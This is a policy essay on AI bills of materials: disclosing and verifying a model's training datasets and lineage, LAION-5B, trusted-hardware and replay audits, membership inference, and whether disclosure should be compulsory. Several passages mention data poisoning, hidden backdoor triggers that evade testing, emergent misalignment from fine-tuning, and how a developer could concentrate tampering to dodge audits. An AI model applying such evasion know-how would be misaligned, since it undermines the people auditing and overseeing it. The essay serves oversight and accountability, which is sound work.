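The firm that sells the medical program can replace the model instead of repairing it, either with one from another developer or with an earlier version, and it can turn off the summaries in the meantime. The firm can do this without knowing which document caused the fault. Replacing a model takes more work than updating a library because a different model will make different mistakes, so the firm would have to test every kind of note again. If both models descend from the general model, the replacement could have the same fault. The lineage entries in a bill of materials would help the firm avoid that.

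### LAION-5B

The LAION-5B case is the best argument for listing datasets despite these difficulties. The German non-profit LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it linked to illegal images. LAION had published links and captions rather than images, so anyone who trained a model on the dataset had first downloaded the images. Those developers urgently needed to know that they had used it, because they might be holding illegal files and had to decide whether to keep distributing models trained on them.

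None of this required anyone to find the images' effect in the weights. A developer would have had to delete the files even if they had not measurably changed its model. The models' users also had reason to care where the data came from, whatever the models produced.

In August 2024, LAION removed 2,236 links and released the cleaned dataset as Re-LAION-5B. The removed links made up about 0.00004 per cent of the dataset, an even smaller share than the poisoned documents in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. An entry that gave only the name "LAION" would not distinguish the two versions, but one with a version number or hash would. So a dataset entry can be valuable even when a problem affects a tiny part of the data, as long as someone has found it.

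Researchers found illegal images in LAION-5B because the dataset was public and they could search it for known ones. Outsiders can't search a company's private dataset this way. If the developer never inspects it thoroughly, even a precise name and hash in a bill of materials may never be linked to a warning.

The case also shows that a dataset entry is best suited to faults that exist in the data regardless of what the model learned from it, such as stolen text, identifiable patient records and licence breaches. If the sample notes in the medical example came from real patients without their permission, the hospital would want to know even if the program never repeated a word of them.

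### What better fields could mend

Some of the weaknesses come from lists that are too vague, and their authors could correct them with a few precise fields.

| Problem | Field that would help | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| A withdrawn or poisoned dataset | Version, with hashes for both the downloaded and the filtered files | Someone to discover the fault |
| Traits passed on through generated data | The model that wrote the data, and that model's base | Whether a trait was passed on |
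| Unexpected effects of fine-tuning | Adapter or full fine-tuning, number of steps, added instructions | A reliable prediction |
| A fault in an earlier model | An exact version, and an identifier for reported faults | Whether the descendant still has the fault |
| Faulty fine-tuning data | Whether the developer kept the data and the starting weights | A cheap repair for faults from pretraining |

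Current proposals give too little attention to the fields for fine-tuning. The G7 list has an element for a model's training properties, but Friedman and Leiserson's shorter list has no separate field for them. The same data produced ten times as many misaligned answers with one training method as with another, so the method is at least as relevant to safety as the dataset's country of origin, which Friedman and Leiserson include among their harder fields.

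The right-hand column contains the failures that no inventory can fix. A bill of materials records what went into a model, but many faults arise from how training combines those inputs. Even a longer, fully accurate list would not reveal these faults, so someone has to study the finished model. The firm's list could show that the larger model wrote the sample summaries, but to find out whether its program leaves out drug doses, the firm would have to run it on notes that contain doses and count how many are missing from the summaries.

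## Checking that a disclosure is true

A firm that doubts an SBOM can run a scanner over the finished product and compare the result with the list. Scanners make mistakes, and Radanliev and colleagues cite research in which SBOM generators often produced different lists for the same software. But if only one of two scanners lists log4j-core, someone can open the package and look for the file.

Nobody can inspect a model and find the dataset it was trained on. Training on the sample summaries made small changes to the medical model's weights but left no file or code for a scanner to recognise. If a model repeats a training passage word for word, that is strong evidence that it was trained on that passage, but it reveals little about the rest of the data.

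### Three claims

A bill of materials for the medical model makes three claims, which people often run together although each needs different evidence.

| Claim | In the medical example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| This is the file described | The weights in the installer are the ones the developer posted | A hash and a signature |
| The developer trained on this dataset | The sample summaries went into the fine-tuning | An attestation, meaning a signed statement that a given process ran on given inputs and produced a given output |
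| The developer trained on nothing else | No real patients' notes went in as well | A complete record of the training, from the starting weights onwards |

The firm can check the file in seconds by computing its hash and comparing it with the one the developer signed. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, tried this on a compressed copy of the model GPT-OSS-20B. When they changed a single byte in one part of the model, their software would not load it. Most other entries were much harder to check. In their earlier pilots, one of which covered Meta's Llama 3.3 models, they found that many entries relied on publishers' statements that nobody could verify. They suggested recording a source and a level of confidence for each answer, and accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer.

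An attestation for the fine-tuning would contain hashes of the sample summaries and the finished weights. Anyone with both files could confirm that they match the record. But the summaries existed before the fine-tuning began, so the attestation would not show which model wrote them or whether the notes they summarize came from real patients.

The hardest claim to verify is that the developer used nothing else. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes that a developer borrowing training data from a public trust could first train on data it had scraped itself, and so proposes checking the whole sequence of saved weights. The medical developer could likewise train on stolen patient records, then fine-tune on the sample summaries and truthfully attest to only that last stage. The firm could rule this out if the attestation also gave the hash of the starting weights and that hash matched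 the general model's public release. It would then know what went into the fine-tuning, but not what went into the general model's pretraining.

### Signed records made during training

A signature on a list that the developer wrote by hand proves only who wrote it. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate platform that runs the training and writes the list instead of the developer.

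1. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings such as the number of passes through the data. The platform accepts no code from the developer, who could otherwise use it to falsify the record.
2. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and records the settings and software.
3. It computes a hash of every input and output and puts the hashes in a signed record.
4. It writes a bill of materials in CycloneDX format, links it to that record and signs it too.
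5. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signatures and compare a file with its recorded hash.

Producing the list took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. Larger files would take longer, because the platform has to read them in full to compute their hashes.

This design requires trusting the platform's operator, rather than the developer, to be honest about the inputs. Anyone who stole the platform's signing key could forge a record for any model. Vandendriessche and colleagues also concede that a poisoned dataset in a valid format would pass unnoticed. The ban on outside code is a serious restriction because developers constantly write their own training programs. The prototype also supports only classification and regression, so the medical developer could not use it to fine-tune a language model.

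### Trusted hardware and transparency logs

Some processors can run a program in an area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs a report with a key that its software cannot access. Outsiders then don't have to trust the developer to report accurately, even when it trains on its own machines.

*Laminator* (2024) applies this to training on Intel processors. The sealed program reads the dataset, trains the model and produces a signature over

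h(finished model), h(model design), h(dataset), training settings,

where h is a hash function. It can also sign a statement that a particular model gave a particular answer to a particular input. If the larger model's owner had offered this service, the medical developer could have kept proof of which model wrote each sample summary.

Laminator ran only on ordinary processors, which are slow for this work. One text classifier with just 2 million weights took 59 hours to train. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to an Nvidia H100, a graphics chip with its own sealed mode. It also handles datasets too large for the sealed memory, which the program reads from an ordinary disk in random order. An attacker could change a record on the disk between readings, so the program computes a number from each record as it uses it and multiplies these numbers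 together modulo a large prime. The product is the same in any order, so it identifies the records however the program shuffled them. The whole procedure added less than four minutes to a Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuning run that took more than four hours.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) connects such records across several stages and companies. Each stage runs in sealed hardware and produces a signed record that includes the hashes of its inputs' records. A public log stores the records in a structure where changing an old entry would change a single hash at the top, so nobody can alter an entry unnoticed. A buyer can start from the finished model and follow the records backwards, but only as far as companies have submitted them, which the log cannot force them to do. For the medical model, the trail would lead from the fine-tuning to the general model and stop there unless the general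 model's developer had logged its own training.

Trusted hardware provides weaker evidence when the developer being checked controls the machine. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between processor and memory, and attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use. Computer owners usually want to keep attackers out, but a developer that wants to hide its training data may own the computer and have months alone with it. Researchers extracted signing keys from Intel chips in the Foreshadow attack of 2018. The evidence would be more convincing if the developer rented the machines from a company with no stake in the result.

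### Replaying part of a training run

Repeating the entire training run would be the most direct check, but it would take as much compute as the original. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a procedure that takes less compute, for an auditor who has the data, the code and the weights saved at intervals during training.

The developer first computes a hash of each item in the dataset and derives a random seed from all the hashes. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in the dataset would completely change the order, so the developer cannot train on one dataset and later invent a more acceptable dataset to fit the same weights.

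The auditor then looks for signs of recent memory. For a passage *d* and saved weights *W*, Choi and colleagues calculate

memorisation = (average error on unseen text) − (error on *d*).

Suppose a model's average error on unseen text stays at 3.2 between two saves, while its error on one passage falls from 3.2 to 3.0. Memorisation of that passage has risen from 0 to 0.2, which suggests that the model trained on it between the saves. The researchers found that memorisation typically peaks at the first save after the model has seen a passage and then fades. An auditor who tests 1 per cent of the data can find stretches of training where the developer skipped data it claimed to have used or invented the saved weights.

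This test cannot detect undisclosed data, because the auditor does not know which passages to try. To find such data, the auditor looks for training intervals in which the weights moved unusually far, repeats the training for those intervals and compares the results. In an experiment with GPT-2, this method exposed a developer who had secretly mixed 5 per cent computer code into one interval of web text. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method would miss a modest amount of data added to only a few intervals, and that it cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors. A backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted would probably go unnoticed. The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training material as it goes.

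Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, combine replay with trusted hardware for a customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model. The company divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few training steps. It stores the numbers that pass between blocks and sends their hashes to the customer. After the training, the customer picks some blocks at random, and a sealed processor recalculates them and compares the results, allowing for rounding. If the company altered *k* blocks and the customer checks a share *π* of them, the chance of catching it is about

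1 − (1 − *π*)ᵏ.

If 22 blocks have been altered, checking 10 per cent of all blocks has a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If only one has been altered, the chance falls to 10 per cent, so a careful cheat would concentrate the changes in few blocks. The method also needs between 131 and 201 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 examples with Llama-3.1-8B. If the medical model were that size, its 4,000 examples, used twice, would need roughly 500 to 800 gigabytes.

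A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip or an auditor. It lets a developer show mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing the data or the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each training step takes 17 to 31 seconds when only an adapter changes. At 2,048 tokens a step, the medical model's 10 million tokens would take 23 to 42 hours, which a determined developer could manage. Pretraining on 10 trillion tokens would take about 2,600 years at the faster rate, even if each step took no longer to prove when all the weights change.

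Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, say that proofs of full training take too much computation to be practical for models of this kind. In their method, the developer instead proves a test result. The developer commits to the model's weights, an auditor chooses the test texts, and the developer proves how well the model did on them. An auditor could use this to measure how well a secret model predicts accurate summaries of notes that contain drug doses, but would learn nothing about the model's training data.

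| Method | What a checker must trust | Measured cost | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed records (Vandendriessche and colleagues) | The platform's operator, software and key | About 0.4 seconds per job | Small models on one consumer graphics card |
| Sealed processor (*Laminator*) | The chip maker and the sealed program | At most 0.32% | 14.7 million weights |
| Sealed processor and graphics chip (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | Both chip makers, and that nobody has tampered with the hardware | Up to 5.6% for training GPT-2, up to 2.3% for fine-tuning | 8 billion weights, fine-tuning only |
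| Sealed processor and public log (Spoczynski and colleagues) | The chip maker and the log's operator | Under 8% | 2 billion weights, fine-tuning only |
| Replay by an auditor (Choi and colleagues) | The auditor, who sees everything | 1.3% of the training computation, plus any retraining | 1 billion weights |
| Replay in a sealed processor (Jin and colleagues) | The chip maker | 11–36% for language models, plus storage | 14 billion weights, fine-tuning only |
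| Zero-knowledge proof (*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*) | The mathematics and the proving software | 17–31 seconds per step | Adapters only |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Laminator and the paper by Chantasantitam and colleagues measure overhead relative to the same training in sealed hardware, so their figures exclude any slowdown from the hardware. Spoczynski and colleagues cite a study that found this slowdown was below 10 per cent for models such as Llama 2.

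These methods could already cover the medical developer's fine-tuning with tolerable overhead. They are far from covering the pretraining of a leading model, which runs on thousands of chips at once. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work, and Spoczynski and colleagues list it as a possible extension. For now, a small developer could prove much more about its fine-tuning than the company that built the base model could prove about pretraining.

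### Tests from outside

A tester without any training records can still use membership inference to try to work out whether a particular passage was in a model's training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts the passage unusually well. Stronger versions compare the model with many reference models, some trained on the passage and some not.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran one of the strongest tests of whether a passage was in a model's training data, using models with up to a billion weights. The test worked better than guessing, but in practical settings it scored below 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one passage from the training data and one from elsewhere, it would rank them in the wrong order more than three times in ten. Few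 people outside the leading laboratories could afford to repeat the test on a leading model, because they would have to train many reference models of similar size.

Suppose a hospital suspects that the medical developer trained on its patients' notes, and a test flags 50 of them. To persuade a court, the hospital would have to show how often the test flags notes that the developer did not use. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that the hospital cannot know this rate for a large model, because nobody has a copy of the model trained without the notes. Running the test on another hospital's notes is a poor substitute, since those notes may differ in style or date.

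The developer could also challenge the evidence itself. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes an investigator who presents such a test to a judge. The accused company runs the same test on similar records it never trained on, and the test flags many of those too. This defence would be especially effective here because medical notes use standard phrasing.

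Zhang and colleagues suggest sounder kinds of evidence, including planted text. The hospital could write 1,000 fictitious notes of the same kind, add one at random to its records and keep the others secret. If the planted note is later the easiest of the 1,000 for the model to predict, the odds of that happening by chance are 1 in 1,000. The hospital can calculate this without retraining a model because it chose the note at random. Zhang and colleagues also accept hidden statistical marks in the data and long passages that the model reproduces as evidence. But planted notes and hidden marks help only data owners who added them before training began.

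All these tests are better at catching a false disclosure than at confirming a true one. A positive result can show that a developer left something out, but a negative result shows very little, because a model can train on a passage without memorising it and no tester can try every passage the developer might have used.

### Inspection

An auditor with access to the developer's records can often use simpler evidence. If the medical developer paid to use the larger model, the bills would probably show which model it used and when. The auditor can also check the fine-tuning files for anything besides the sample summaries, interview staff, and compare download logs with the declared datasets. A developer would find it difficult to falsify all of this evidence consistently, although it doesn't amount to mathematical proof.

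Confidentiality is the main objection, because a large developer will not readily hand over its data and weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a computing cluster that the developer and the auditor both trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The auditor receives only hashes of the training records. The developer loads the records onto the cluster, which runs the auditor's checks and outputs only the result. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests a simpler arrangement in which outside checkers see the records but are legally bound to keep them secret. That would probably be enough for the medical developer, but hardly for two companies competing to build the same product.

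Under the Cyber Resilience Act, most manufacturers assess their own products, and an authority sees the SBOM only if it asks. This works reasonably well for software because customers, competitors and security researchers can scan a product once it is on sale and may find a library that the manufacturer left out. An AI developer that leaves out a dataset is much less likely to be caught. Self-assessment would therefore provide weaker assurance for training data than for code, even with the same fines, so inspection has to partly replace scanning.

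Inspecting every developer closely would be impractical. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that repeated every training run would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. It would be more realistic to inspect developers at random or after a complaint, and to replay only the training intervals that look suspicious. If the auditor lacks suitable hardware, Choi and colleagues suggest having the developer rerun a chosen interval and save the model's weights more often, so that the auditor has to repeat only a small part.

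An inspector can check only what the developer has kept. Developers of large models routinely save weights during training, but they also need to keep the exact data, its order and the random seeds. The medical developer would need to keep only its 4,000 examples, the hash of the general model it started from, its training settings and its bills for the larger model.

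## Whether disclosure should be compulsory, and who should see it

The Cyber Resilience Act's SBOM duty does not apply until December 2027, so nobody can measure its effect yet. But companies have been making SBOMs for years, and researchers have studied how accurate those lists are and whether anyone reads them. Their findings are relevant to AI because a list of models and datasets is harder to make and check than a list of libraries.

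### How accurate the lists are

In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) generated SBOMs for 10,000 popular projects in ten programming languages on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared GitHub's own generator with three other free tools. GitHub's SBOMs lacked suppliers' names, so none contained all the US minimum elements of 2021. For 600 projects, they also worked out the true list of components from package managers, registries and project files. The table shows the average share of those components that each tool found.

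| Tool | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 98.4% | 80.3% | 66.4% |
| GitHub | 38.2% | 86.7% | 57.3% |
| Trivy | 54.9% | 26.5% | 32.3% |
| Syft | 36.9% | 40.0% | 34.1% |

If another flaw like Log4j's appeared, a Java firm would very probably find the affected component in a list from Microsoft's tool, but might well miss it in one from GitHub's. GitHub's tool leaves out a component's own dependencies when it does not know which version of that component the project uses. The tools also list components that the software does not contain. For Python, on average, fewer than half the entries on the best tool's lists matched a real component.

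Two tools can list the same component but give different versions of it, and a firm needs to know the version to tell whether a flaw affects it. In Go projects, the results from GitHub's and Microsoft's tools matched on 76.8 per cent of components, but on only 32.6 per cent when the versions also had to match.

Some of the disagreement comes from deliberate choices by the tools' makers. Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested three generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. They compared the results with each project's lockfile, which records the exact version of everything the package manager installs. On the JavaScript projects, cdxgen found 99 per cent of the components, Syft 44 per cent and Trivy 33 per cent. Syft and Trivy scored lower partly because they mostly leave out components used only for development, such as testing tools, which customers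 never receive. In one project Syft listed all 2,249 components needed to run the program and none of the 4,930 needed only to develop it.

But Syft did not apply this rule consistently. In projects that used other package managers, it listed both kinds. When Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs, which a careless reader could take to mean that a program had no outside components. The tools also gave the same component different names. In one project, two of them listed "react-dom", while the third listed the modified version that the project used, "@hot-loader/react-dom". Prado and colleagues warn that once the law requires SBOMs, a manufacturer could unknowingly break it because of the tool it chose.

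The official definitions of a component are partly to blame. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane et al., 2026) tested five SBOM generators on six programming languages. The tools were good at finding components that a package manager installs, but missed almost all of those that enter a program while it is compiled or running. On the paper's reading, code that a program loads while running is a component under the BSI's definition but not under the Cyber Resilience Act's. The paper proposes a security-based definition that covers any outside part that the manufacturer ships as executable code or that runs with the product. This definition would settle many disputes about software, but it would exclude training data and probably a plain file of weights.

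Medical device makers have had to deal with these problems early. The research non-profit MITRE studied them for the US Food and Drug Administration. *Considerations for Managing Challenges in Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) Data Normalization* (Chase, Christey Coley and Zuk, 2026) describes a 2024 exercise in which participants produced SBOMs for the same products. The SBOMs often differed significantly, for example in how many components they listed. Few device makers told MITRE that they had trouble matching different names for the same component, although some of their large suppliers regularly had this trouble. Chase and colleagues suspect that many device makers are too new to SBOMs to have met the problem, or avoid it by using a single tool. They suggest that each company keep a central record of accepted names.

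Chase and colleagues also found that the tools are improving quickly. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) describes a meeting of government specialists who recalled that there had been no SBOM tools in 2021 and thought that by 2025 the tools were close to producing good lists, though only with effort from the user. However, better tools cannot supply information that nobody recorded. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) reports that every tool tested was less than 20 per cent accurate on suppliers and licences, often because the software projects had incomplete records. Publishers of AI models leave similar gaps on their download pages, so automatic tools for AI will have the same problem.

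### Whether anyone uses them

The best interview evidence is discouraging but old. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (Williams and Migues, 2025) reports on interviews in 2022 and 2023 with 61 people at nine companies, chosen because they took supply chain security seriously. The researchers scored each company on 73 tasks from 0 (not started) to 1 (fully adopted), in steps of 0.25. The average was 0.19 for delivering SBOMs to customers and 0.03 for using SBOMs from suppliers. The average would be 0.03 if one company had begun to look into using them and the other eight had done nothing.

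More companies now make SBOMs. In ENISA's 2026 survey, 78 per cent of respondents said their organisations had started making them, but 44 per cent were still at the pilot stage or using SBOMs in a limited way. Another 25 per cent had adopted them broadly, and 9 per cent had a mature, automated process. Asked about formats, 28 per cent reported using a proprietary format or no standard one, which may not satisfy the Act's requirement for a commonly used format. Even so, 79 per cent expected to be ready by December 2027, according to Digital Watch's *ENISA finds Cyber Resilience Act driving SBOM adoption across industries*. The coming duty has clearly encouraged investment. However, the survey relies on companies' own reports and does not measure whether they fix flaws any faster.

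Help Net Security's *Software supply chains are heading for a transparency test* describes respondents using SBOMs to manage vulnerabilities, keep inventories and assess suppliers. Much of this use seems to be internal. One participant in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), a meeting of industry specialists, had received few requests for SBOMs from customers but relied on them to track the company's own components. Other participants complained that some companies treat the SBOM as a formality, or edit the results to make their software look free of problems.

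A company that reads its suppliers' SBOMs can still miss known flaws. Rosso (2025) used 16 realistic SBOMs to test tools that look up the listed components in vulnerability databases. Some tools failed to look up certain components and gave no warning, so a user would have assumed those components had no flaws. The tools' developers responded promptly with updates. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) found that projects with published SBOMs still left serious flaws in their dependencies unpatched for several months. The SBOMs may have helped even so, since projects without them could be slower to patch.

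### The change in US federal policy

After the executive order of 2021, US agencies that wanted to use certain software products first had to obtain a form in which the producers vouched for their own development practices. The White House budget office withdrew that requirement on 23 January 2026 (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, the office's director, Vought (2026), called the old policy "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real spending on security.

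Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, but each can now decide whether to ask for the form and whether to require producers, by contract, to provide a current SBOM on request. For cloud services, Vought advised agencies to ask for an SBOM of the system as it runs. Six months later CISA urged organisations to request SBOMs that meet its new minimum elements, while stating that these "do not create new requirements". US policy therefore encourages SBOMs but lets buyers decide whether to require them.

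Vought gave no figures to show that the old policy had failed. His complaint about compliance fits the interviews by Williams and Migues, who suspected that companies saw attestations and SBOMs as paperwork that nobody strictly enforced. But that would justify enforcing a rule as much as dropping it.

### Proposals for AI

The argument for requiring an AI bill of materials now is that lives already depend on products that contain AI. Daniel Bardenstein, chief executive of the security company Manifest Cyber, made a large part of this argument in CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*. He cited medical devices, weapons and cars, and said that trusting the AI in them starts with knowing what it is, where it came from and how its makers trained it. Bardenstein has built a tool that generates AI bills of materials, so he has an interest in demand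 for them. He did not call for a law, and he worried about how easily organisations could apply the G7's list. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has already included AI bills of materials in its technical guidelines.

A buyer can start requiring disclosure without a new law. A US agency could put the G7's list into a contract, just as it can now ask for an SBOM, and a defence ministry could do the same for a weapon system. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to prepare AI bills of materials internally, possibly because it expects the government to ask for them. They also cite as a precedent the US defence act for 2023, which made government contractors certify that they do not use chips from three named Chinese companies. That requirement is much narrower than a full list and easier to meet.

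Friedman and Leiserson nevertheless oppose requiring AI bills of materials before there is agreement on what they should contain. If every buyer wrote its own list of fields, the firm that sells the medical program would have to describe the same model differently for each hospital, and a hospital with many suppliers would receive files that its software could not compare. They fear that industry would then fight the whole idea. Experience with software bills of materials supports their caution, since the tools that generate them still differ in which components they list. Agreeing on a field also does not ensure that it gets filled in. The US minimum elements have included the supplier's name since 2021, and five years later the common tools still leave it blank.

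Their own plan has two parts that would run at the same time. Buyers would immediately add a contract clause requiring the supplier to keep an inventory of all the software, models, datasets, retrieval sources, tools and services in its AI system. The inventory would have to be good enough for the supplier to assess quickly whether a new flaw affects the system. The supplier would not have to hand over the inventory or use a particular format, but it would have to keep a machine-readable SBOM for the code. The payment card industry already has a similar rule for software.

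Meanwhile, companies, researchers and officials would agree on minimum fields. Under Friedman and Leiserson's model legislation, an official would consider 21 suggested fields, publish the minimum fields within 540 days, and have them added to procurement rules within a further 180 days. If the law passed in January 2027, new contracts would therefore require the fields from about the end of 2028. Friedman and Leiserson advise against fixing the fields in the law because the technology changes too quickly.

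If an inventory stays with the supplier, the buyer has to take the supplier's word that it exists and is adequate, as Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge. They expect contract law and penalties for false claims to deter lying. They also argue that a bill of materials is easy to enforce, because anyone can see whether it exists and is well formed, and any undeclared part that turns up in the product is a breach of contract. This argument works for code but is much too optimistic for training data, because a buyer has little chance of discovering an undeclared dataset. A valid format also proves little. The files that Erfan and colleagues generated from Hugging Face had perfect scores for required fields, even when they named no dataset.

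The G7 working group kept its list voluntary. CISA told CyberScoop to expect the list to grow as the technology advances. Adding to it is easier if nobody's legal compliance depends on the current version. Dmitry Raidman, a co-founder of the security company Cybeats who has built a tool that generates AI bills of materials, thought the list covers 80 to 90 per cent of what is needed but deals poorly with what happens while a system is running.

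The EU's public training summaries suggest that a voluntary list would get little response from the leading developers. The six best-known developers published no summaries in the first months of the duty, when nobody could enforce it, then published mostly vague ones as fines became possible. The threat of a penalty can therefore produce documents, but their quality depends on how precise the required fields are and whether anyone checks the answers.

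Others would put the effort into testing what a system does. Friedman and Leiserson accept that a list of parts cannot describe how an AI system behaves at a given moment, particularly an agent that fetches outside data, uses tools and acts on its own. But they argue that methods for monitoring such systems, though promising, are too immature to require of everyone. Another argument for testing is that even a complete and accurate list would not have led anyone to expect that a model trained on insecure code would give harmful answers on other subjects. Liang and colleagues chose to have developers prove test results instead of training.

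Testing and disclosure reveal different things, however. A test of the medical program could reveal missing drug doses, but not that another company had found the same fault in the larger model, or that the sample notes came from real patients. A tester also needs to know what to look for, and a hidden trigger phrase could go undetected through thousands of ordinary tests. If money is short, a firm should first test for the faults that would harm its own users, then use lineage to decide which other faults to test for. Under EU law, the Commission can both demand a general-purpose model's documentation and evaluate the model.

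### Who needs to see what

A company can keep a record without publishing it and show different parts to different people, but most arguments about compulsory disclosure treat disclosure as a single act.

| Audience | What it would use the record for | Least detail that would do |
|---|---|---|
| The public, including researchers and rights holders | Finding out whether a developer used a certain work, and studying the data | Names and versions of datasets, and the websites crawled |
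| Firms that build on a model | Matching warnings to their own products, and choosing suppliers | The model's exact version, its lineage, and identifiers for fine-tuning data |
| Authorities | Investigating faults and checking what developers have told others | All of this, with the training records behind it |

Trade secrecy is a serious objection to publication because competitors could read the disclosure too, but it is stronger for some fields of the disclosure than for others. A competitor could learn a lot from the proportions of a developer's data mix and its filtering methods, but much less from the name of the base model. OpenAI has publicly named three of the models that generated training data for GPT-6 Astra, so at least some information about lineage is not too valuable to reveal.

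The objection is weaker for firms that build on a model, because a developer can bind them to confidentiality by contract. It still applies to some extent, because a leading developer has thousands of business customers, some of which compete with it, and information shared with all of them would not stay secret. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that a European company that wants to avoid data collected without privacy safeguards could ask the developer for a certificate or an outside assessment on that point, without seeing the sources. The objection is weakest for disclosure to authorities, because the law already obliges them to protect confidential information.

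The security objection is that a list of parts helps attackers. *zkSBOM* (2026) explains that a detailed SBOM can reveal how a supplier designed its product and which dependencies to attack. For AI, someone who knew which public datasets a developer regularly downloads could plant poisoned documents in them, and someone who knew which published model a product contains could practise attacks on a copy. Both risks come mainly from making the list public. But secrecy gives limited protection, because attackers can already guess that a leading developer uses Common Crawl, and anyone who can download a model's weights can compare them with those of the models it was likely built from. Developers who offer their models only as online services, without releasing the weights, gain most from secrecy.

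*zkSBOM* proposes that a supplier keep its component list private but answer questions about individual components, with a cryptographic proof that each answer agrees with the list. For example, a hospital that hears about the Log4j flaw has to decide whether to disconnect a clinical system or keep running it at risk, and for that it only needs to know whether the system contains Log4j. An AI developer could answer in the same way whether it trained on a particular release of a dataset. Firms that build on models would get most of what they need in an emergency, and the rest of the list would stay hidden.

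This approach has two difficulties for AI. Unless the developer limited who may ask, a competitor could reconstruct much of the list by asking about every well-known dataset in turn. The proof also covers only what is on the list, so if the developer had left a dataset out, the system would give a valid proof of a false answer. For software, the hospital could check for omissions by scanning the product.

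Another objection is the burden on developers, who have to keep the record no matter who reads it. The medical developer could save its few training records with almost no effort while doing the work, but reconstructing them a year later might be impossible. Once the record exists, publishing it takes little extra work, while answering every customer's questionnaire separately could take a lot, so a short public form may be the easiest option for a small developer. The burden is heavier for recipients. According to Digital Watch, ENISA's respondents had trouble getting SBOMs from suppliers, connecting them to known flaws and finding staff with the right skills. These problems would be worse with AI, which has no equivalent of the CVE catalogue for flaws in models.

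The case for compulsory disclosure is strongest for disclosure to firms that build on a model, because they would have to act on a warning. The fields they need most, the model's exact version and lineage, are also among the least secret and the easiest to record. At present the AI Act entitles these firms only to a general description of the training data.

### What a confidential record leaves out

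The Cyber Resilience Act addresses the objections about secrecy and security by having manufacturers keep the SBOM in their technical documentation, which authorities can demand but customers cannot. The same arrangement for training data would let developers record far more than they would publish. An authority investigating a poisoned dataset could see the exact release and hash, while the EU's public summary might give only a broad category.

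Researchers would lose a lot if a confidential file were the only disclosure. If only such a file had connected Stable Diffusion to LAION-5B, the Stanford Internet Observatory could have reported that the dataset contained illegal images, but not that the model had been trained on them. Researchers also couldn't trace a model's lineage across companies, because each company's file would go no further than its own suppliers.

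Rights holders would learn nothing from a confidential record that only a product security authority could see. A newspaper cannot enforce its rights against a developer if it does not know that the developer scraped its articles, and the authority would have no reason to tell the newspaper. The record could therefore supplement the AI Act's public summary but not replace it.

The Act's arrangement would also be slow if applied to AI. Manufacturers keep the SBOM rather than filing it, so an authority that heard about a poisoned dataset would first have to guess which developers to ask and then send each one a reasoned request. A better design for AI would let a researcher report a bad dataset to an authority, which would search records that developers had already filed and warn those affected without naming them publicly. However, a central store of these records would be a target for thieves.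 The yes-or-no answers proposed in *zkSBOM* could reduce that risk, because the authority could ask every developer about the dataset without collecting their records.

### Using the Act's existing powers for AI

The Commission could try to bring AI into the SBOM through Article 13(24), which lets it specify the SBOM's format and elements. If a file of weights counts as a component, the name of the model it came from is naturally one of the "supply chain relationships" that an SBOM should record under the Act, and the Commission could reasonably add a field for it. A field for training data is harder to defend. The Commission could describe the data as a detail of the model, but a manufacturer could object that this indirectly adds something the product does not contain.

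If weights are not a component, neither field would apply, and the Commission would need the EU's legislators to change the definition. Even if weights are a component, the new fields would not cover another company's model that an app calls over the internet, because the Act excludes that service. The Commission could start with a lineage field that applies whenever a manufacturer lists a model and allows "unknown" as an answer. This would add little work and would show how much manufacturers know about the models they ship.

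Article 13(25) lets authorities collect SBOMs to study the EU's dependence on particular software components. It might also help to show how far products rely on a few base models. Suppose the authorities collected SBOMs for 200 office software products, and 120 of the products included a fine-tuned model, each with a different name. Suppose also that 90 of those models came from the same base. If the SBOMs recorded which base each model came from, the authorities could see that a single fault in the shared one could affect nearly half the products. Without that information, they would count 120 separate models.

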